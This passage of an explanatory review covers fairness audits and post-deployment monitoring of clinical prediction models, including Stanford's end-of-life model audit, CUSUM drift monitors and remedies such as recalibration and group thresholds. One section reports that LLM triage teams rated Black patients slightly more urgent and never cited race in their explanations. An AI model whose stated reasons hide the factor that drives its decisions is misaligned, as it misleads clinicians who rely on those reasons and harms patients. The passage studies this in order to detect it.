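A model's developers may not have evaluated its fairness before a hospital adopts it. Rountree and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, reviewed 45 highly cited papers, 23 on predicting cardiovascular disease and 22 on predicting severe covid-19 or death from it, and found that none evaluated a fairness metric. The researchers had expected the covid-19 papers to do better because fairness metrics were well known by the time the pandemic began.

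The review also found that comparing AUC or similar measures between sexes or races was "somewhat common", and such comparisons are already part of a fairness audit as usually defined, so "none" sounds worse than it is. The papers did not discuss what the differences meant for patients. The search was also narrow, covering two diseases and the first 1,000 Google Scholar results for each. It included only highly cited papers in prominent journals, which favours older work.

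Many of the papers could not have compared racial groups well. Among those with data on race or ethnicity, 13 of the 14 cardiovascular papers and five of the ten covid-19 papers drew more than half their participants from one group.

Makers of AI devices disclose even less. Eric Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, read the FDA's public summaries for 130 devices and found that 17 mentioned performance in demographic groups. A larger review by Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, covered 692 devices and found that 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests. The makers may have told the FDA more, but a hospital choosing a device sees only the summaries. Most of these devices read images, so the figures are at best rough evidence about sepsis or readmission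 models.

### Stanford's audit of two end-of-life models

Stanford's hospitals wanted to hold more advance care planning conversations, in which seriously ill patients explain what care they want near the end of life, and needed a model to suggest which patients to approach. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) audited two candidate models. They also recorded the resources the audit required, which few auditors have done.

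Epic's End-of-Life Index is a regression model with 46 inputs that estimates any patient's risk of dying within a year. Stanford's own model, which staff in general hospital medicine were already using, has 13,189 inputs and covers only patients in hospital. The audit tested both models in the cancer wards and in hospital medicine, and also tested Epic's in primary care.

The researchers asked doctors the "surprise question", whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year (two years in primary care), because waiting to see who died would have taken a year or more. A "no" counted as a positive label. The researchers encouraged replies with bags of chocolates, and 70 of 79 primary care clinicians and 18 of 22 hospital doctors responded. Two oncologists, both co-authors, labelled all the cancer patients.

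| Setting | Model and threshold | Cases | Flagged | Sensitivity | PPV | Positive labels per predicted death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | Epic, 15% | 338 | 9% | 37% | 83% | 4.1 |
| Cancer wards | Epic, 45% | 150 | 21% | 27% | 88% | 3.0 |
| Cancer wards | Stanford, 25% | 114 | 75% | 89% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Hospital medicine | Epic, 45% | 305 | 11% | 20% | 76% | 2.5 |
| Hospital medicine | Stanford, 25% | 225 | 38% | 69% | 80% | 1.5 |

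The last column is a poor test of calibration. A doctor might not be surprised by the death of a patient whose risk is 30%, so positive labels should outnumber deaths even if the model is perfect. In primary care, the audit also compared a one-year prediction with a two-year question. Earlier studies that checked the surprise question against actual deaths found sensitivities from 12% to 93%.

The comparison between the models is not quite fair either. Stanford's model had a lower threshold, so one would expect it to catch more people. Doctors could also see its flags when they answered, and one oncologist occasionally looked at them for patients with rarer cancers.

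### Hispanic men whose race was "Other"

Neither model performed differently by sex. The audit's most worrying result was for Hispanic patients on the cancer wards whose race the hospital had recorded as "Other". Epic's model flagged 2 of the 22 whom the oncologists had labelled positive (9%, compared with 27% overall). It flagged 2 of the 9 women and none of the 13 men.

PPV did not show this. The model flagged two Hispanic patients, and both had positive labels, so PPV for the group was 100%. Several of Stanford's clinicians considered PPV the most important measure because it reflected how often they would agree with a flag.

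The result is uncertain because it rests on only 13 men. The study's bootstrap interval for them ran from 0% to 0%, which is far too narrow, and an exact method gives 0% to 25%. If the model were as likely to miss these men as anyone else with a positive label, it would miss all 13 about once in 75 times. The audit examined many groups, so a result like that could occur by chance. Some patients also appear more than once because they returned to hospital, which further weakens the evidence.

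The predicted risks are more convincing. They averaged about 8% for all the Hispanic men in this group and 23% for all patients, although the oncologists gave positive labels to similar shares of each (76% and 70%). The model may have scored these men low because of their age, since it also missed all 11 positive cases among patients aged 21 to 40, and the audit did not break down results by ethnicity and age together.

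Lu and colleagues acknowledge that either the model underestimated these men's risk or the oncologists overestimated it. They lean towards blaming the model because the oncologists' answers were similar across groups. Answers varied more in hospital medicine, where doctors gave a positive label to 18% of Hispanic patients with race "Other" and 44% of patients overall. Nobody knows which group's labels were closer to the truth.

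According to the paper's abstract, both models had lower sensitivity in these men. For Stanford's model, this finding is based on two positive cases in hospital medicine, both of which the model missed. Its sensitivity was not lower in these men on the cancer wards.

A health system that has time to wait may audit a model against real outcomes. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025), UC Davis Health compared its own model's predictions of unplanned hospital admissions and emergency visits with what happened over the next 12 months, by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood deprivation. This method does not rely on doctors' guesses, but it counts patients who needed a hospital and could not get to one as having stayed well.

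### What the audit cost

The Stanford audit took 344 person-hours, with 145 in primary care, 88 in the cancer wards and 111 in hospital medicine. The often-cited figure of 115 hours is the average per setting. In each setting the work took eight to ten months, mostly because people were busy with other things or waiting for replies.

The audits took an average of 115 hours, including 48 for data processing and analysis. Asking clinicians for labels and organising the chocolates took 24 hours each, while the clinicians needed only about seven hours to answer. About a quarter of the labels for Epic's model and nearly half of those for Stanford's were then lost when the answers were matched to the models' scores and patients' records.

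Writing and rewriting code and slides took about 40 of the 115 hours, so the researchers think a repeat would take 75. At that rate, a hospital with 50 models would need 3,750 hours, or about two full-time staff for a year. Models with a recorded outcome, such as readmission, should take less time because nobody has to collect labels. Even so, the federal estimate of one hour to review all of a hospital's tools looks far too low.

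The researchers presented the results to the people deciding whether to use the models and collected ten survey responses. All ten respondents said that overall performance, performance by group and the make-up of the data would affect their decision, and nine said the same of calibration. This is weak evidence that audits change decisions, because the decision makers were predicting their own behaviour, had helped with the audit and were co-authors of the paper.

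The respondents' complaints are probably more reliable. Eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits, and five named lack of access to data. Two of the five responses from oncology mentioned small samples. One respondent doubted that a model could be fair or unfair in itself, because flagging more patients from one group might help them in one setting and harm them in another.

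### Chest X-rays

The best-known findings on intersectional groups come from models that read chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on large public datasets and counted how often the models labelled patients with a recorded abnormality as healthy. This happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients insured by Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes. The rate was even higher for some combinations of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

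Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that the study could not separate a biased model from biased data. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports and may have made more mistakes for some groups than for others. Because the researchers had split each dataset at random, the test images had the same faults as the training images.

Using a single threshold for all groups may also explain some of the gap, since the models tended to raise fewer false alarms in the groups where they missed more abnormalities. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker and colleagues (2023) adjusted the test images for differences between the groups in their make-up and in how common disease was, which removed part of the gap but not all of it.

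The 2021 study is therefore good evidence that these models missed recorded abnormalities more often in some groups. It is much weaker evidence that training made the models unfair, and it is not a sound basis for estimating how much worse a current model performs for Hispanic women.

### Alarms that come too late

Sensitivity also doesn't measure how early an alarm comes, which matters in intensive care. A model might catch 80% of cases of circulatory failure in both men and women, but give four hours' warning for men and 20 minutes' for women. An auditor comparing only sensitivity would find the model fair, although staff would have little time to help the women.

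*FAMEWS* (Hoche and colleagues, 2024) is a free tool for auditing early-warning models. It compares how many events the model catches in each group and how far in advance the alarm comes. It also compares how often measurements are missing, which may help explain gaps between groups. Users can define groups by medical characteristics as well as demographic ones.

The tool can also recalculate PPV as if prevalence were the same in every group. If a gap in PPV then disappears, it came from differences in prevalence. Nurses would still answer more false alarms for each real one in the group with less disease, so there is reason to report both the original and adjusted PPV.

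### Changing one word

All these audits compare different patients, so the auditor has to work out how much of a gap comes from the patients and how much from the model. A paired test avoids this problem by giving the model the same patient's record twice with one detail changed. Economists have tested employers this way by sending out matching job applications under different names.

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested language models on emergency triage. These are not clinical prediction models in the usual sense because they choose a triage level rather than estimate a probability. The researchers wrote short descriptions of 120 real emergency cases and changed only the patient's race, so that "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male". Five copies of a model triaged each version separately on a five-level scale, then saw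 some or all of one another's answers in two rounds of discussion. The model then combined their answers into a decision.

Combining five models with four ways of sharing answers gave 20 kinds of team, and each went through the cases three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, case versions with Black patients received more urgent triage on average than those with White patients. In the other three runs, the averages were equal.

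The gap was small, between 0.019 and 0.069 of a triage level depending on the team. A gap of 0.05 would result if the Black version of one case in 20 moved up a level and the rest stayed the same. All 60 runs used the same 120 cases, so they are not 60 independent pieces of evidence, but the direction of the effect hardly depended on the model or on how the team was organised.

An audit of accuracy by group would have missed this gap. For 60 of the cases, the researchers compared the teams' decisions with the triage level in the hospital's records. Each model's average error differed by no more than 0.034 of a level between the Black and White versions, though that is not much smaller than the gap itself. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so rating a few Black versions as more urgent usually made the decisions for them slightly more accurate.

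Reading the decisions one by one would not have helped either. In a further experiment, two of the models gave reasons for their answers, and race appeared in none of the 1,983 explanations for the differing decisions. Telling the model to be fair when it combined the answers, or hiding race from it at that stage, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02. Warning every copy about bias from the start made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 teams. Leaving race out of the descriptions altogether removes the gap by definition, and Wang and colleagues found that it barely reduced accuracy.

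A paired test doesn't use recorded outcomes, so missed diagnoses and faulty labels cannot distort it. It also doesn't need a large sample from each group, because the auditor can create a version of every case for any group. This would be very useful for auditing intersectional groups, although the study did not test any.

But the test detects only the effect of the detail the auditor changes. The cost-predicting algorithm didn't use race, so changing a patient's race would have left every score the same and the algorithm would have passed. The UK Biobank diabetes model that used ethnicity would have failed, although using ethnicity made it more accurate and more useful for Asian people.

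## Monitoring after deployment and responding to a failed audit

Each of these audits covers a fixed period, but a hospital may use a model for years. In that time the mix of patients changes, staff start to record diagnoses differently and treatments improve. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that early in the covid-19 pandemic, patients' symptoms and characteristics changed so much that one sepsis model produced 43% more alerts and staff temporarily turned it off.

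Such changes may affect some groups more than others. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this fairness drift. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 80% in both men and women at launch, and 90% of the patients with the outcome are men. If sensitivity later falls to 78% in men and 62% in women, overall sensitivity is about 76%. A hospital that monitored only the overall figure would see a small decline and miss the 16-point gap between men and women.

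### Ten years of drift in surgical models

Davis and colleagues trained three models on operations from 2013 at American veterans' hospitals. The models predicted death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. Their inputs were modeled on those of a widely used surgical risk calculator and left out race. The researchers then measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men. The whole study covered 1,739,666 operations.

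For each outcome, they compared the original model with a copy that they recalibrated whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from the observed ones. They recalibrated for all patients together, as hospitals usually do. In 2013 all three models had higher false positive rates in men than in women, which one would expect with a single threshold, because women had fewer complications. This is what happened to that gap:

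| Model | Gap in 2013 | Original model, 2014–2023 | Times recalibrated | Recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 12.5 points | Widened | 2 | Widened less |
| Readmission | 11.4 points | Widened | 6 | Stayed near its 2013 size |
| Pneumonia | 9.3 points | Widened | 4 | Widened about as much |

Results by race were more stable, except for the pneumonia model, whose false positive rate rose faster in Black patients than in White patients. Recalibrating the model improved its performance in both groups but did not close the gap.

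The pneumonia model's calibration also shows why a hospital should not track gaps alone. The calibration gap between men and women narrowed over the decade, but only because the predictions for men got worse. Recalibration helped men more than women, so in later years the updated model had a larger gap than the one left unchanged. An update based on all patients mostly fits men, because women had only 9% of the operations. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred the unchanged model, a mistake much like levelling down.

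This is good evidence that a model's fairness can change after launch, and that routine updates can improve or worsen it. The researchers call the study exploratory, and they did not correct for testing many trends, so any single trend is less certain. Even this dataset was too small to follow other racial groups. It included 11,396 operations on Native American and Alaska Native patients after 2013, or about 290 a quarter, with about three deaths among them at the average death rate of 1%.

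### How a CUSUM monitor works

A gap that grows slowly may look like noise in any one quarter. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) monitor, a method from factory quality control, adds up small deviations until they are too large to ignore. *KAISEN* applies it to the equalized-odds gap, which is the larger of the differences in sensitivity and false positive rate between two groups:

1. Measure the gap in several batches of patients while the model is working normally. The average is the baseline.
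2. For each new batch, subtract the baseline and a small allowance from the gap.
3. Add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a set limit.

As a formula:

new total = max(0, old total + gap − baseline − allowance)

Suppose the baseline is 20 percentage points and the allowance is 0.5, and the gap widens from batch 4 onwards.

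| Batch | Gap | Gap − 20.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 17 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 28 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 30 | 9.5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 27 | 6.5 | 24 |
| 7 | 31 | 10.5 | 34.5 |
| 8 | 29 | 8.5 | 43 |

The alarm sounds at batch 6 with a limit of 21, at batch 7 with a limit of 31, and at batch 8 with a limit of 41. Raising the limit makes false alarms less likely but exposes more patients to a faulty model before the alarm sounds.

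*KAISEN* measured this trade-off on its synthetic patients. The researchers generated three patient samples for each of the 16 diseases, giving 48 runs of 40 batches, with 1,200 patients per batch. From batch 20, they made the model miss more cases among patients who had Medicaid or no insurance. They set the limit at four, six or eight times the standard deviation of the baseline gaps, or about 21, 31 and 41 points on average.

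| Limit | Shifts detected (of 48) | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | 1.5 batches (about 1,800 patients) | 59 | 10 batches |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | 2.5 batches (3,000 patients) | 27 | 21 batches |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | 2.9 batches (about 3,400 patients) | 11 | 52 batches |

The monitor's performance depended much more on the patient sample than on the disease. With the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of samples, in which the monitor missed no shifts. Seven of the eight missed shifts came from another set, which had no false alarms. Its baseline gaps were the noisiest, so the formula gave it the highest limits, which made real changes harder to detect.

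Three sets of samples are too few to show how often this would happen in practice, but the problem is plausible. *KAISEN* estimated each standard deviation from only eight batches, and an estimate from so few can easily be a quarter too high or too low. The paper recommends that each hospital decide how many false alarms it can tolerate, set the limit using its own data, and repeat this when its patient population changes.

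Monitoring many small groups is harder still. A hospital that monitored 20 groups with the middle limit could expect about one false alarm per batch. The disadvantaged group in *KAISEN* was also large, at about 30% of patients. If a group makes up 5% of patients and 10% of its members have the outcome, a batch of 1,200 patients contains six cases from that group. One extra missed case would lower the group's measured sensitivity by 17 points.

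### When successful treatment looks like a false alarm

A CUSUM monitor relies on recorded outcomes being comparable over time. But as with a one-off audit, treatment that prevents the outcome can make a model look worse in the group that got better care. PPV can fall sharply. Suppose a model flags 100 patients in each of two groups, and 40 in each would deteriorate without extra treatment. If staff prevent 30 of the 40 cases in one group and only 10 in the other, the recorded PPV is 10% in the first group and 30% in the second.

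The error can also change over time. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, describe TREWS, a sepsis warning system that led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner. Clinicians' responses to its alerts depended on their earlier experience with them. If staff come to trust such a system and act faster, its recorded PPV will fall even though the model has not changed.

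Monitoring only the patients who got no extra treatment gives an overall error rate or AUC that does not represent everyone's, because these patients mostly have low scores. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues propose comparing outcomes over time among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. If 15% of untreated patients with a score of 20% used to deteriorate and 25% do now, something has probably gone wrong.

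This works if clinicians' treatment decisions depend only on the score and other recorded facts. It also works if clinicians use unrecorded information, such as how ill a patient looks, provided the resulting bias stays constant. It would fail if clinicians became better at spotting the sickest patients, because the untreated patients would then be healthier than before at the same score. The method also needs some high-risk patients to go untreated, and there may be very few if clinicians follow most alerts.

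### Randomising treatment and other remedies

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared six CUSUM monitors for a readmission model. In their simulations, clinicians could either book a follow-up appointment or discharge the patient without one. The monitors checked one of three things:

- PPV and its counterpart for unflagged patients, the share who do not have the outcome, across everyone.
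- The same two measures in each of several groups chosen beforehand.
- Whether predicted risks were too extreme in any of those groups.

For each check, the researchers tried two sources of data. In one, the hospital partly randomised who got an appointment. If high-risk patients have a one in five chance of getting no appointment, each one who gets none is counted five times, to make up for the high-risk patients who did get one and whose untreated outcomes can't be observed. Randomisation is hard to justify when the treatment is known to help. It might be acceptable for a follow-up appointment of uncertain value, but not for antibiotics in a patient with suspected sepsis.

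When clinicians decided on treatment as usual, the hospital has to estimate each patient's chance of treatment from past decisions to check positive predictive value (PPV). The PPV checks use weights based on these estimates, and a very small estimated chance makes the results unstable. Accurate models make this problem worse, because clinicians have more reason to follow them.

The check for extreme predictions needs no such weights, and it detected changes more reliably than the other methods that allowed for treatment. A monitor that ignored treatment was sometimes the fastest to detect a change and sometimes among the slowest. Randomisation helped only when the change affected patients who got the less common treatment. These results all come from simulations. The check for extreme predictions also has a drawback for many clinical models, because for predictions below 50% it tests only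 for underestimated risk. Most patients' readmission risk is below 50%, so the check would mostly miss overestimates. It can also raise an alarm about a model that was badly calibrated from the start and has not changed.

Even a perfect measure of accuracy may not show whether a model is helping patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that limits radiotherapy for terminal cancer to the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it. Without radiotherapy these patients die even sooner, and the model's AUC rises.

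The opposite can happen when a hospital starts treating high-risk patients whom it previously left untreated. The treatment helps these patients, but it lowers the AUC by bringing their risk closer to everyone else's. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nobody's outcome. A regulator that required calibration among all patients to stay constant could therefore penalise useful models. Hospitals should also track outcomes such as deaths from sepsis in each group, although these can change for reasons unrelated to the model.

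### Recalibration, retraining and group thresholds

When an audit finds a gap, the hospital should first check whether the records or the label could explain it. If the model caused the gap, the right fix depends on which measure it failed.

*KAISEN* tested two fixes that do not require retraining. The first recalibrated the predictions separately for each group without changing the ranking of patients within a group. It improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs, but reduced the equalized-odds gap in only 19 and increased it in 28. Recalibration is therefore a reasonable fix for inaccurate risk estimates but an unreliable one for unequal error rates. The second fix added a separate decision threshold for each group. It reduced the gap in all 48 runs, and the average gap fell from 51 points to 22.

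Group thresholds also have serious drawbacks. They treat patients at the same risk differently and require staff to know each patient's group when they use the model. In the United States, thresholds based on race would also expose a hospital to a claim of intentional discrimination. *KAISEN* warns that group thresholds need explicit legal, ethical and clinical oversight.

Retraining on newer data can correct for changes in patients or coding, but those data may include the effects of the model's own alerts. If treatment saves many flagged patients, a retrained model may associate their warning signs with low risk. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation in which a model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of patients without the outcome whom it correctly leaves unflagged) after one retraining. Using one model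 can also make another less accurate. A model that predicts death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity after the hospital began using another model to predict acute kidney injury.

Any fix needs to be checked on new patients. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) used CUSUM monitors to track 21 models, most of them outside medicine, after a fairness fix. Nine models triggered an alarm almost immediately because the fix had never brought their fairness gap below the study's limit of 0.1.

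### Correcting for combinations of attributes

A developer can also correct for bias when updating a model. Lett and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the emergency admission models described earlier, at an adult hospital and a children's hospital. They compared *marginal debiasing*, which corrects for race, ethnicity and gender separately, with *intersectional debiasing*, which corrects for their combinations.

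They tried two methods. One applied multicalibration to the finished model. The other trained the model to reduce the highest false negative rate in any group while keeping overall performance high. This avoids levelling down, since making the model worse for one group does not help another. The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times, using a random half of the data for training and the other half for testing. These are the average calibration errors across intersectional groups:

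| | Adult hospital | Children's hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Marginal debiasing | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Intersectional debiasing | 0.065 | 0.080 |

At the children's hospital, intersectional debiasing reduced the average false negative rate from 10.8% to 10.2%. At the adult hospital, given the reductions reported earlier, the model with intersectional debiasing would identify 17 more of every 1,000 admissions in an average group than it would without debiasing, but only seven more than with marginal debiasing.

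AUC barely changed at either hospital. The main decline in performance was at the children's hospital, where training for lower false negative rates reduced the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.67 to 0.64. This area summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity. Most of the decline was at high thresholds, where the model catches fewer than half of admissions. A hospital that reserved beds only for the most certain admissions might notice more wasted beds, but one using a lower threshold would see almost no difference.

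Lett and colleagues set a minimum group size of 0.1% to avoid fitting corrections to chance variation. At the children's hospital, this is only about 22 visits, and three or four of them would end in admission at the average rate. That is very little data for a reliable correction, but patients in smaller groups get no correction of their own.

The label, hospital admission, is also a concern because it depends on a doctor's decision as well as the patient's illness. At the adult hospital, 39% of White patients' visits ended in admission, compared with 14% of Black patients' visits. Age and severity may explain much of this difference. But if doctors wrongly sent some Black patients home, debiasing would make the model better at predicting those mistakes.

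### Restricting or withdrawing a model

If no fix works, the hospital can limit where or for whom it uses the model, or stop using it. According to *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, whether and when a hospital should pause a tool because of fairness drift is an unsolved problem.

Whether a hospital should keep using a model that fails an audit depends partly on how well its staff would do without it. A model that misses more cases in one group than in another may still miss fewer in every group than staff working alone. If staff alone would catch more cases in one group than the model does, the model is probably harming that group, and the hospital should stop relying on it for those patients. A hospital can make this comparison only if it measured its staff's performance before installing the model.

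### Who decides and who pays

The vendor can usually change the model, while the hospital chooses the threshold and decides how staff respond to alerts. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an American Medical Association issue brief which argues that doctors, developers and healthcare organisations each have distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. The association says that doctors should not have to protect patients from a faulty tool when they control little of its design or use. It represents doctors, who would benefit from sharing liability, but its argument is sound for fairness drift, because a doctor who sees a few sepsis patients a month cannot notice a ten-point gap between groups.

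A hospital committee is best placed to make the immediate decision about a model that fails an audit, because it can see local results and turn the model off. But it may be reluctant to give up a tool it chose and paid for. A regulator would be more independent and could warn other hospitals using the same model, but in the United States no regulator routinely receives these results for every model.

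Contracts will matter more once HTI-5 ends the federal duty to disclose facts about predictive tools. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, offers hospital leaders sample contract clauses and a checklist for auditing a tool before they buy it, and assigns specific decisions to specific leaders. It is an opinion article and does not test whether these measures make models fairer. For monitoring, the most useful terms would be:

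- access to every patient's score, including those below the threshold
- notice before each update, with results by group for the new version
- a deadline for the vendor to investigate a gap that the hospital reports
- the right to stop using the model without a penalty, and to share the audit results with other hospitals.

By default, the hospital pays for monitoring, which can take a lot of staff time, as Stanford's audit showed. Vendors could spread the cost across all their customers, but they have a reason to prefer reassuring results. Independent monitoring funded by a fee on vendors would avoid this conflict. Drug companies' fees help pay for the FDA's reviews in a similar way.

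Small hospitals have too few patients for this monitoring, as well as too little money. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for them and for safety-net systems, which treat many poor and uninsured patients. Suppose a hospital has ten sepsis cases a month, two of them in a minority group. The hospital would take about 12 years to collect the 290 cases per group needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. Fifty such hospitals pooling their results could collect them in three months. Pooled results would not reveal a fault at a single hospital, so each would still have to check that its own data reach the model correctly and that staff respond to alerts equally quickly in every group.
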